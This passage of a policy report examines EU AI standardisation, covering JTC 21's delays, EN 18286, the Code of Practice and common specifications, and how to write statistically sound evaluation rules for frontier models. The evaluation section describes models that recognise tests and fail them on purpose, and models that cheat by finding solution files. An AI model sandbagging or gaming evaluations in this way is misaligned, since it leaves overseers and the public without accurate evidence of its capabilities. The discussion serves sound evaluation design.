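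In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the committee and tries to include different groups. She was still not satisfied about transparency, and pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* announced the outcome, a request that the Commission make the process more transparent. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply, and her request came six weeks after EN 18286 took legal effect, but it could still affect the standards that JTC 21 has yet to finish.

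### Why JTC 21 ran late

The committee missed its deadline of April 2025, and then a target of August 2025. Pouget and colleagues give the amended request's deadline as 31 August 2025, but the committee's slides, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give August 2026. Missing the first deadline had no automatic consequence, because the request stayed in force.

The slides give three reasons for the delay: the standards are complicated and the first of their kind, consensus among so many interests takes time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. The third reason is a drawback of openness that people rarely mention. A committee that attracts hundreds of newcomers gains knowledge of AI, but somebody has to teach them to write requirements that an auditor can check.

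In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the committees, stepped in. On 30 September they put off new projects that had nothing to do with the Commission's request. In mid-October they adopted two exceptional measures:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments.
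- If a draft won its enquiry vote, CEN and CENELEC could publish it straight away, without a formal vote.

CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reported that the six drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and that several committee members thought the measures would undermine consensus and could have serious unintended consequences. CEN-CENELEC replied in its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* that the measures were temporary, that working groups would still see each draft, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. JTC 21's chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of the experts' concerns.

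The small drafting group is the easier measure to defend, because drafting took most of the time for EN 18286 and a few people can usually finish a text faster than a hundred. The drawback is that the working groups lose some control over their drafts, since they comment on the text at the end instead of agreeing it.

Skipping the formal vote saves less time and gives up more. Revising EN 18286, the quality management standard, and voting on it again took under five months. Under the October measures, if a draft passes its enquiry, comments on it are held for the next version of the standard. The quality management draft was properly revised because it failed its enquiry in January 2026. If it had narrowly passed, CEN and CENELEC could have published it without fixing the problems behind those 1,288 comments. Companies would then have built their procedures around a text that the committee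 was already planning to change.

### Postponing the high-risk rules

With the standards late, the Commission proposed to postpone the law's deadlines. It presented its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital rules, on 19 November 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). An agreement in principle followed on 7 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for standalone high-risk systems were due to apply. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The timetable for general-purpose models did not change.

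The postponement spared companies from having to comply before any standard had been cited. But it came so late that careful companies had to prepare for August 2026, while those that bet on a delay saved money. Lawmakers who expect standards to be late could instead tie duties to standards in the original law, for example by having a duty apply 12 months after the relevant standard is cited, with a final date that applies whether or not the standard exists.

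The delay will also have effects after 2027. As Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains, the Act covers high-risk systems in service before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could start using a recruitment system in mid-2027 and keep it outside the high-risk rules for years by not changing its design significantly. If a late standard delays the law, participants who dislike the law may also have a reason to prolong the argument. No public evidence shows that anyone in JTC 21 did this, but it would be hard to tell because the minutes are closed.

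### The main standards in late 2026

EN 18286 is well ahead of the other standards. The table draws on the July 2026 list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards office, and on earlier progress reports in the ETUC newsletter. It also includes EN 18286's citation in October.

| Standard | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
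| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft finished in December 2025 and sent to the Commission; still in development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Now in three parts, all in development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Shared with the Commission for preview by November 2025; in development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Due to reach the Commission by 15 June 2026; in development in July 2026 |
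| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Same target and same stage as the bias standard |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development in July 2026 |

CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. EN 18286 gives companies over a month more than the year of preparation that Pouget and colleagues wanted. Any standard for standalone systems that the Commission had not cited by 2 December 2026 leaves companies less than a year to prepare, despite the postponement.

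The gap matters most for risk management, because prEN 18228 is the text that should supply the missing method for judging acceptable risk.

### Warning signs that a committee is failing

Lateness alone doesn't prove that a committee is failing, because a difficult standard may deserve the time. CEN and CENELEC already have to report to the Commission every six months on the AI request. Anyone who commissions standards could ask for similar reports and look for these signs:

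- The finishing date moves away almost as fast as time passes. In August 2024 JTC 21's chair expected to finish by the end of 2025, about 16 months away. By October 2025 the target was the last quarter of 2026, up to 14 months away. More than a year of work had brought the end about two months closer.
- National votes keep failing over the same points. A single lost vote can be healthy, as it was for EN 18286. A second loss on the same objections suggests that the authors can't resolve them, or that they are political questions which a technical committee should hand back to legislators.
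- Difficult subjects disappear. Pouget and colleagues note that a working group may drop controversial material to get a text through, leaving a standard that covers less than the Commission asked for. In February 2026 JTC 21 had a draft on accuracy and robustness, numbered prEN 18229-2. In Luxembourg's July list that number belongs to transparency, and no major project has accuracy and robustness in its title. The committee may only have renumbered its drafts, but the Commission should be able to say where the subject went.
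- The text repeats the law, or lets each company choose its own test. A vague standard can win every vote because nobody has a reason to oppose it. One check is to give the draft to two auditors and see whether they reach the same verdict on the same system.
- Nobody outside can learn who employs the authors. The committee may be perfectly balanced, but it can't prove this to a critic.
- Comments go into a "next version" that has no editor and no date. CEN and CENELEC promised that JTC 21 would begin preparing the next version immediately after publishing a standard without a formal vote. If that work doesn't start within a few months, the shortcut has become permanent.

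## Writing an evaluation or deployment requirement for a frontier model

EN 18286 lists the procedures a company must have and sets no score. A rule that can hold back a frontier model needs to be more definite, because the developer, the evaluator and possibly a court must all be able to tell whether a particular model met it. Drafting one involves seven choices. An imaginary rule about hacking might settle them like this:

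1. Harm: people with little technical skill use the model to shut down hospital networks.
2. Capability: the model gets from an ordinary staff account to full control of a network without human help.
3. Tasks: 60 simulated hospital networks that the developer has never seen.
4. Effort: specialists spend four weeks improving the model's prompts and tools, with its safeguards switched off, and practise on other networks.
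5. Pass mark: the model makes one attempt at each network and takes over none.
6. Response to a fail: the developer may release the model only to vetted security teams until outside evaluators find that its safeguards stop the attack.
7. Retest: every six months, and whenever the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or loosens its safeguards.

Evaluators can't shut down real hospitals, so the capability in line 2 has to stand in for the harm in line 1, but the two never match exactly. A model that can't take over a network by itself would pass, even though it might write emails good enough to trick staff out of their passwords. A real hospital's security staff, whom the simulation leaves out, might stop a model that takes over all 60. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science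 (nine countries and the EU), advises them to define what they are measuring before they start and to record what the definition excludes. Here, they would record that it excludes tricking staff.

Badly chosen tasks can conflate a model's knowledge with its tendency to refuse requests. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark developed with NIST's AI centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Roughly 30 frontier models generally got about half of them right, and the best got about 67 percent. The models also answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use. A regulator can't turn 67 percent into a pass mark without knowing what a trained chemist or a novice with a search engine would score. Refusal needs a separate test, because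 a developer can change a model's filters overnight without changing its knowledge.

The fourth choice, elicitation, is easy to neglect. It means drawing out what a model can do, for example with better prompts, extra tools or more computing time per answer. A careless test favours release because it can miss some of what the model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches what likely attackers could manage.

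Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks that count towards the result. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of tasks for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final run. If only 60 simulated hospitals existed, the final run would use 12 to 18 of them.

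The consequences of failing a test affect how honestly people run it. If the only response is a ban, everyone involved will be tempted to find a reason why a narrow fail was really a pass. Allowing limited release to security teams makes the consequences less severe, and the developer can earn a wider release by improving its safeguards. Those safeguards must then be tested by people trying hard to get round them.

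### What a clean result proves

Suppose the model fails on all 60 networks. If its true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9 percent

At that rate, a user who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (1 − 0.049)^20). A model that never succeeds in the test could therefore still probably succeed for a criminal who keeps trying.

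| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of success in 20 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,169 | 0.26% | 5% |

The true rate could be zero in every row. But if the rule is meant to resolve uncertainty in the public's favor, the people writing it have to plan for the upper bound. They should also write the limit in terms of what an attacker can do, such as the chance of success in 20 attempts, because a success rate per attempt makes the model sound much safer than it is.

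A long test can also fail a model that is well below the limit. With 299 trials and no successes allowed, a model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the limit, would still fail about a quarter of the time. Allowing one success while keeping the 1 percent bound takes 473 trials, and the rule has to set that number before testing begins. If a developer whose model succeeded once in 299 trials can then ask for another 174, a model exactly at the 1 percent limit passes about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The International Network regards preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve the plan before they begin, as best practice.

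### Repeated tasks and models that recognise a test

These figures all assume that the attempts are independent. Building 299 different hospital networks would be expensive, so testers will want to reuse them. Suppose they make ten attempts on each of six networks, and the model either always or never succeeds on a given network. The 60 failures then count as only six, and the upper bound rises from 4.9 to 39 percent.

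The attacker's 20 attempts may not be independent either. If a model can always take over one network in 20 and never the others, someone who keeps attacking the same hospital has a 5 percent chance of success no matter how many times they try. Someone who tries a different hospital each time has about a 64 percent chance, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better still.

NIST's statistics report, AI 800-3, addresses part of this problem. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. The two need different calculations, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting. NIST tried its method on results from 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks and found that it often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The hospital rule needs the general figure, since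 criminals won't attack only the networks in the test.

More trials don't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises the test on 48 of the 60 networks and fails those on purpose. Only 12 trials are then genuine, which puts the upper bound at 22 percent. If it recognises all 60, the result is no evidence of what it would do for a real user, and another 6,000 such trials wouldn't change that. Evaluators can look for signs of suspicion in a model's text, but the International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is an open research problem. A sensible rule would at least count a test as inconclusive, not as a pass, if the model often mentions being tested.

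Models can also score too high by cheating, for instance by finding a solution file that someone left in the test environment. Evaluators therefore need to read the transcripts as well as the scores, and the requirement should give them the right to do so.

### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The EU had independent experts, appointed by its AI Office, draft the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and chair its four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher and Turing Award winner, led the group on technical risk mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on internal risk management, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission counted nearly 1,000 participants at the opening meeting on 30 September 2024.

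The first draft came out on 14 November, and the groups discussed it the following week. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the draft drew on a public consultation and a separate workshop for companies that provide models. The second draft followed on 19 December.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (11 March 2025) made the most visible changes to the safety rules. The chairs removed the key performance indicators, which were meant to measure whether a company was keeping its commitments, and strengthened the reporting duties instead. LexisNexis described the change as a move from prescriptive rules to expectations about results, with more room for providers to choose their methods. The draft contained 16 commitments for providers of the most advanced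 models, and the final safety chapter has 10.

Dropping the indicators made the Code less likely to go out of date, but it also made a breach harder to prove. The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), often requires companies to use at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company can't meet that duty forever with a method from 2025, and the Code doesn't specify which method will satisfy the AI Office next year.

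The Code is much stricter about how companies test their models than about how much risk is acceptable. Companies must normally bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate access, including to the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the company has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or it couldn't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception could excuse many companies while good evaluators are scarce. Each company decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable, and METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies that follow the Code, has a section for that decision. The AI Office can challenge the decision, but it has no common numerical limit to compare it with.

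The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the planned date. The work took a little over nine months from the opening meeting, compared with almost 41 months for EN 18286. The chairs could listen to 1,000 people and then decide, without needing consensus or a vote of national bodies. But the participants had no way to reject a text they disliked, and the office that enforces the rules had picked the authors.

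The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists twenty-one companies as full signatories, including IBM, Microsoft and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list. Companies that refuse to sign can expect stricter checks, according to the French law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*.

The AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage reviews of the Code when appropriate, but sets no date for one. In the meantime, the Office can change how companies read the existing text. It chairs a taskforce of signatories, and at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, it explained that data on how people use a model can help assess the model's risks after release. It also took a narrow view of the clauses on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. The German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote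 Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that companies may rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Such guidance can tighten a rule quickly, but it would be a poor way to add a new one, because only the companies and their regulator take part in the meetings.

### How NIST writes its evaluation guidance

NIST's staff write a draft themselves, ask the public for comments and then revise it. Nobody has to follow the final document. The most relevant document for frontier models is AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which the agency's AI centre released on 30 January 2026. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results.

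The centre gave the public 60 days to comment, and asked among other things which practices were missing and when other kinds of test would work better. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers submitted findings on the reliability of AI agents. Eighteen civil society organisations asked for explicit civil rights requirements and benchmarks for fields such as housing and lending, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the comment.

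NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the centre did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders can't easily check which objections it rejected or who made them. By contrast, the editor of EN 18286 had to propose an answer to every comment. NIST's process requires less of its authors, but it hasn't produced a final text quickly. The International Network's guide still linked to the first draft in July 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

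| Document | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing the risk that people misuse a model | Second draft, January 2025; comments due by 15 March 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | First draft, January 2026; comments closed 31 March |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark results | Published |
| AI 200-2 | Designing a tailored assessment of an AI system | First draft, August 2026; comments closed 6 October |
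| SP 2400-801 | Measuring how much a model helps a user | First draft, 24 November 2026; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

NIST announced its newest draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It concerns the kind of experiment that a biological weapons rule would need. A draft can be useful before it is final. The International Network, for example, based its own guide partly on AI 800-2. But a regulator would be unwise to make a company's right to sell a product depend on a text that NIST may still change. Even with a final version, someone with political authority would have to set the pass mark, and the International Network's guide leaves out the interpretation of results.

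NIST has also tried to speed up the private committees. In March 2025 it began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", early texts for committees to work from, with AI testing as one of the first two topics. It later released a detailed outline of the testing draft for comment. This might have helped JTC 21's many newcomers.

### Keeping a requirement up to date

Evaluators call a test saturated once every new model can do its tasks. When a test of dangerous ability is saturated, every new model fails the safety requirement, and the regulator has to hold them all back or ignore the result.

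If a model has been trained on leaked questions and answers from a test of dangerous capabilities, it may look more dangerous than it is, which is a problem mainly for its developer. Leaks from a test of safeguards favour the developer, because a model can learn to refuse the 500 known requests and still answer a new one. A dishonest developer could also use leaked hacking tasks to train its model to fail them.

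A model's abilities can also change without retraining. The International Network notes that the same model may perform quite differently depending on which company runs it and with what settings. Users may also discover prompts the testers never tried. The retest clause in the hospital rule misses both cases until the next six-monthly test. It should also cover a change of provider or settings, and any credible report that someone has made the model do what it failed to do in the test.

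**Secret test sets** are the most direct remedy for leaks. NIST's reserved-data programme lets outside experts contribute tasks and see how leading models do on them, while developers learn how their models compare. The first tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. But each use of a test can expose its questions. If an evaluator runs it on the developer's own servers, the developer can record them, so the contract has to forbid this or the model has to run elsewhere. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions. One answer is to publish each set after its last use.

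Only the test questions need to be secret. Publishing the number of trials, the elicitation rules and the pass mark would give an attacker little help, and outsiders need this information to judge whether a pass means much. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House withheld even the framework's metrics.

Secret questions still become too easy, so a requirement also needs a **review date**. Hassabis suggests quarterly updates, which are reasonable for the tasks but probably too frequent for the pass mark. JTC 21's deadlines showed that a date has little force if missing it has no consequences. If the review is late, it would be better for passes under the old test to expire, so that developers also have a reason to want the new test finished. Letting the whole rule lapse would reward anyone who delayed the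 review.

The EU fixes the aim in law and leaves the methods open, which avoids much of this rewriting because evaluators can adopt a better test without waiting for a legislature or a committee. Like the licensing of evaluators, this approach works only if officials can recognise a bad test. It also makes results harder to compare, because two companies may reach the same conclusion with very different tests.

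The hospital rule could combine all three remedies. A legislature could set the harm, the response to a failed test and a limit such as a 5 percent chance of success in 20 attempts. A technical body could publish the testing procedure, review it on fixed dates and keep the simulated networks secret. It would then have to report that 60 trials without a success are far too few to show that a model meets the limit, and that about 1,170 would be needed even if every trial were independent. Legislators would have to choose publicly between paying for the longer test and accepting more risk.

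## Getting a standard changed when its authors cannot be ordered to change it

The hospital rule relied on a technical body to review its test on fixed dates. If that body is a private committee, its members can miss the date or vote the revision down, and the regulator usually can't overrule them. In a few industries, such as American electricity, a statute lets the regulator order a revision. Elsewhere the regulator has to use its control over the standard's legal effect. It can recognise only part of the standard, stop recognising it, stay with an older edition or write its own rule. These steps leave the committee's document unchanged but make it less useful to the companies that rely on it, which gives them a reason to ask the committee for a better one.

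### A new request or a formal objection

Suppose the monitoring clause in EN 18286, the quality management standard for the AI Act, lets a company track a system's overall accuracy without checking whom it rejects. In 2028, several recruitment systems start rejecting older applicants after routine updates, although their providers all followed the clause. The providers still have the presumption of conformity, and the committee responsible for the standard is busy with other work.

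The Commission's mildest option is to send CEN and CENELEC a new request to revise the standard by a certain date. Regulation 1025/2012 gives them a month to accept or refuse. Amended requests are routine. The Commission's *A Notification under Article 12 of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2026), for example, announced a draft amendment in July to its request for standards under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products. But the old edition keeps its legal effect while the committee works, so providers lose nothing if the revision takes three years.

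Article 11 of the same regulation allows a stronger measure, the formal objection. A national government or the European Parliament can tell the Commission, with a detailed explanation, that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission then has to consult experts and decide what to do. Companies, campaign groups and members of the public don't have this right, so the rejected applicants would first have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

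The objector also has to show that the standard falls short of the law, which is easier for some products than for others. If a law bans toys containing more than a certain concentration of a chemical, and the standard's test can't detect that concentration, the standard clearly falls short. The AI Act requires risk to be reduced to an acceptable level but gives no figure to compare a standard with, so a government could reasonably think a standard allows far too much risk and still struggle to prove that it falls short of the Act. Vague legislation therefore makes standards harder to challenge by formal objection, as well as harder to write.

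### Restricting or withdrawing the citation

If the Commission accepts the objection, it can withdraw the standard's citation from the Official Journal or keep the citation with a restriction. In 2015 it restricted the citation of a standard for earth-moving machinery because the clause on the driver's field of view wasn't good enough for hydraulic excavators, whose drivers may not see someone standing nearby. The Commission excluded that clause for excavators, but manufacturers could still rely on the rest of the standard.

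The Commission could treat EN 18286 the same way and exclude the monitoring clause. This would not make any recruitment system illegal, but providers would have to show by some other means that their monitoring met the Act. They would keep the presumption of conformity for everything else. A restriction can be a greater burden for companies that sell biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, they can assess their own products only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If the Commission restricts part of a standard, they need an outside assessor for that part.

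Keeping a bad standard out of the Official Journal is easier than removing one. If a government objects before the standard is cited there, the Commission must consult a committee of national governments but doesn't have to follow its opinion. Once the standard is cited, a large enough majority of governments can block the Commission from restricting or withdrawing the citation. By then, companies in every member state may have built their procedures around the standard, and they will probably have told their governments so.

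Complete withdrawal also leaves companies with nothing to follow. Small providers may have relied on the standard because, unlike large ones, they can't pay lawyers and engineers to defend their own methods. The committee knows that a regulator with no replacement ready will therefore hesitate to withdraw even a poor standard.

### Common specifications

The Commission can issue the replacement itself as a common specification, a set of technical requirements that it adopts with national governments voting on the text. A common specification gives the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The EU already has some for medical devices, including one from 2022 that sets minimum accuracy for HIV tests, so common specifications can contain the kind of numerical pass mark that EN 18286 lacks.

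The European Commission's *Article 41* gives the conditions for using one under the AI Act. The Commission must first have asked for a harmonised standard, and one of four things must have happened:

- none of the European standards organisations accepted the request
- they didn't deliver the standard by the deadline
- the standard doesn't deal adequately with fundamental rights
- the standard doesn't comply with the request.

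Article 41 also requires that the Official Journal has not cited a harmonised standard covering the same requirements, and that the Commission does not expect to cite one "within a reasonable period". This makes the tool much better for filling a gap than for correcting a mistake. The flawed monitoring clause would qualify on fundamental rights, since age discrimination is a fundamental rights problem, but somebody would first have to get its citation restricted or withdrawn. Even then, a provider might argue that the condition wasn't met, because Article 41 requires that no reference "has been published" and one once had been. That reading would defeat much of the article's purpose, but clearer drafting would have prevented the argument.

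The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, has missed every deadline reported for the Commission's request, which satisfies the first condition. But CEN and CENELEC have been aiming to finish the key standards by the end of 2026, so the Commission could hardly say that it expects no citation within a reasonable period, which the Act doesn't define. A committee that always seems a few months from finishing can therefore delay a common specification for a long time without refusing anything.

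Article 41 also covers general-purpose models, including frontier models. But before the Commission could adopt a common specification for them, it would have to request a harmonised standard and see the request refused or badly carried out. The current request concerns high-risk systems. If legislators expect to need a technical rule for frontier models at short notice, they would do better to have the Commission request a standard for these models in advance, or to waive the condition in emergencies.

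Once a common specification is in force, a provider that doesn't follow it must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The committee can still replace the specification with its own standard, because when the Commission cites a harmonised standard covering the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping parts of the specification. Committee members who dislike the Commission's version therefore have a good reason to finish theirs.

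### Why the EU's court treats these standards as law

The Commission has stronger reasons to police harmonised standards than their voluntary status suggests, because the Court of Justice regards them as part of EU law. It first said so in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016). The builder of a youth centre in Dublin had bought crushed stone to lay under the floors, but the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. The stone was covered by an Irish standard that reproduced a European harmonised one, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice had jurisdiction to interpret a text from a private organisation.

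The Court answered that they did. Private experts had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and given it legal effect by citing it in the Official Journal. The standard was also needed to carry out an EU directive, which set only general requirements for building products. The ruling didn't make the standard compulsory. The presumption of conformity also didn't decide the builder's contract claim, since a product can be presumed fit for sale under EU rules and still not be what the buyer paid for.

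*Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the ruling at issue in the Ombudsman's inquiry, annulled the Commission's refusal to release four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel in products that touch the skin. Two non-profit organisations had asked for copies, and the Commission had refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards organisations, which sell their texts. The Court reasoned that if a standard is part of EU law, people may need to read it to find out whether a product meets the law that protects them. It did not decide whether such standards can have copyright.

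The Commission must therefore release cited standards of this kind on request. The earlier case, *James Elliott*, has a less direct effect. The Court's argument depended on the Commission's control over the process, which makes it hard for the Commission to cite a standard without checking it and then blame the committee. After the ruling, the Commission checked drafts more thoroughly and hired outside consultants to compare them with the law. This makes it more likely to catch a defect before citation, when it is easiest to deal with, but it also adds delay.

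After the 2024 ruling, ISO and IEC, which earn money from selling their standards, objected to giving the texts away. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, reports that the Commission has received no harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts to cite since March 2024, while litigation continues. The copyright dispute could therefore hold up a European committee's attempt to fix an AI standard by adopting a better international one.

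### The dispute over common specifications

The shortage made common specifications more attractive to the Commission. Ten EU laws already allowed them, and in 2025 the Commission proposed extending them to sixteen more through a package called Omnibus IV, which covers machinery, protective equipment and other products outside the AI Act. It argued that companies without a standard often have to pay for an expensive outside assessment, which a common specification would spare them.

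Kommerskollegium accepts the need for common specifications as a fallback but objects that the proposal was vague about when the Commission could use them and did not clearly require harmonised standards to come first. Harmonised standards have an established drafting process and rules on who may comment, but the proposal left open who would write common specifications and whether smaller firms or consumers would have a say.

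Industry groups added that the Commission had misdiagnosed the delay. According to EGMF, which represents garden machinery makers, they blamed late citation and the system of outside consultants in a joint statement. On this view, many standards are finished and waiting for the Commission, so a second drafting system would duplicate the experts' work without removing the obstacle. This is somewhat persuasive for older products, but it doesn't fit EN 18286, which spent far longer in drafting than with the Commission. Fixing those problems also wouldn't help when a committee won't make a change.

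The European Parliament's internal market committee tried to narrow the proposal in February 2026. The European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus IV)* (2026) describes a version in which the Commission could act if a standard was refused, late or non-compliant, and otherwise only as a last resort to address an urgent concern. Negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments reached a compromise on 9 June, and the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) sets it out. The compromise differs from the AI Act in several ways that matter for revisions.

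| | AI Act, Article 41 | Omnibus IV compromise |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must have requested | A harmonised standard | A new standard or a revision |
| Special ground for stepping in | The standard neglects fundamental rights | The standard doesn't satisfy the requirements it aims to cover |
| Existing citation | No reference "has been published" | No reference is in force |
| Acting without a request | Not allowed | Allowed if international bodies' refusal to cooperate blocks a standard, for 48 months |
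| A company that uses another method | Must justify it as at least equivalent | May choose another appropriate method |

The Omnibus IV wording is better suited to a defective standard. It expressly covers a failed revision, and it applies once a bad standard has lost its citation. It also addresses part of the complaint about secrecy, because the Commission must publish information about any contractors who help with the drafting in a last-resort case. The last-resort route is narrow. It deals with the dispute with ISO and IEC but would not help if a new danger appeared and a European committee moved too slowly. Amending Article 41 to match the first three rows would be a modest change that would let the Commission replace a defective AI standard without a dispute about tenses.

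### The proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012

The Commission is also trying to change the system that produces the delays. It counts slow standard-setting among the "Terrible Ten" barriers to the EU's single market, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* by KAN, the German commission that follows standards for workplace safety. As of the summer, the European Commission planned to present a revision of Regulation 1025/2012 around the end of September as part of a wider European Product Act, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*.

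The proposal, published on 6 October 2026, is a new regulation that would repeal the old one. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports that it contains binding deadlines and would let the Commission send requests to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, after consulting those three. The power to send requests elsewhere could put more pressure on a reluctant committee than the deadlines. At present, only the three organisations can write harmonised standards, and the Commission's only alternative is to write its own text. If the Commission could give the work to another competent body, the committee would risk losing the subject altogether.

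Several other changes would matter for AI. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), interim documents could help companies show conformity before the full standard is finished, and the Commission could make more use of outside technical specifications. Online repositories would make standards written under EU law free to read, in line with the 2024 ruling. *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, from the Romanian news site Gândul, counts 3,650 harmonised standards among about 27,000 European standards. Standards bodies would also have to publish a list of everyone who takes part in developing each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), by the Greek open technologies organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ. If the list had to include participants' employers, it would supply the information Corporate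 Europe Observatory couldn't get from JTC 21.

The Commission expects the reform to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. That would help battery makers more than AI regulators, since EN 18286 took less than three and a half years and was still late. For a test that needs replacing every few months, interim documents and outside specifications would be more useful than speeding up the ordinary process.

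The proposal would keep common specifications as what the Commission calls a targeted fallback. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ points out that the procedure proposed for them differs from the one in Omnibus IV, and warns that having both could fragment the system. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) lists common specifications and the uncertain legal status of harmonised standards among the problems that prompted the reform. Her organisation, OpenForum Europe, supports the proposal, which would give open-source groups more access to standard-setting. The Parliament and the Council still have to approve it, so none of these powers is available yet.

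### The American preference for private standards

American agencies also prefer private standards by default, but they can abandon one more freely. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs them to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless this would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard when a suitable private one exists has to report its reasons. But the White House budget office's guidance on the Act, Circular A-119 (last revised in 2016), counts a standard as impractical if it would be inadequate or ineffectual for the agency's purposes, so agencies don't have to accept a weak one.

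The circular also encourages agency staff to join committees, where they may vote, and warns them not to dominate. Joining is often the easiest way to get a standard changed. An official who explains in a meeting why the agency won't adopt a draft can save the committee a year of work. But the agency needs staff who know the subject, and the committee can still outvote them.

If persuasion fails, the agency can keep citing the older edition. Incorporation by reference usually causes trouble because the law lags behind improvements, but it also protects the law when a committee weakens its standard. Suppose a regulation on hospital hacking cites a test with 1,170 trials, and developers pressure the committee into cutting the next edition to 60. The regulation still requires 1,170 until the agency decides otherwise.

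An agency can also adopt a standard with changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission incorporates particular editions of the mechanical engineers' code for reactor components into its regulations and attaches conditions where it disagrees with them. This resembles a restricted citation in the EU, except that the American agency can use the same regulation to replace a requirement it rejects with its own.

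### Writing a separate rule, or threatening to

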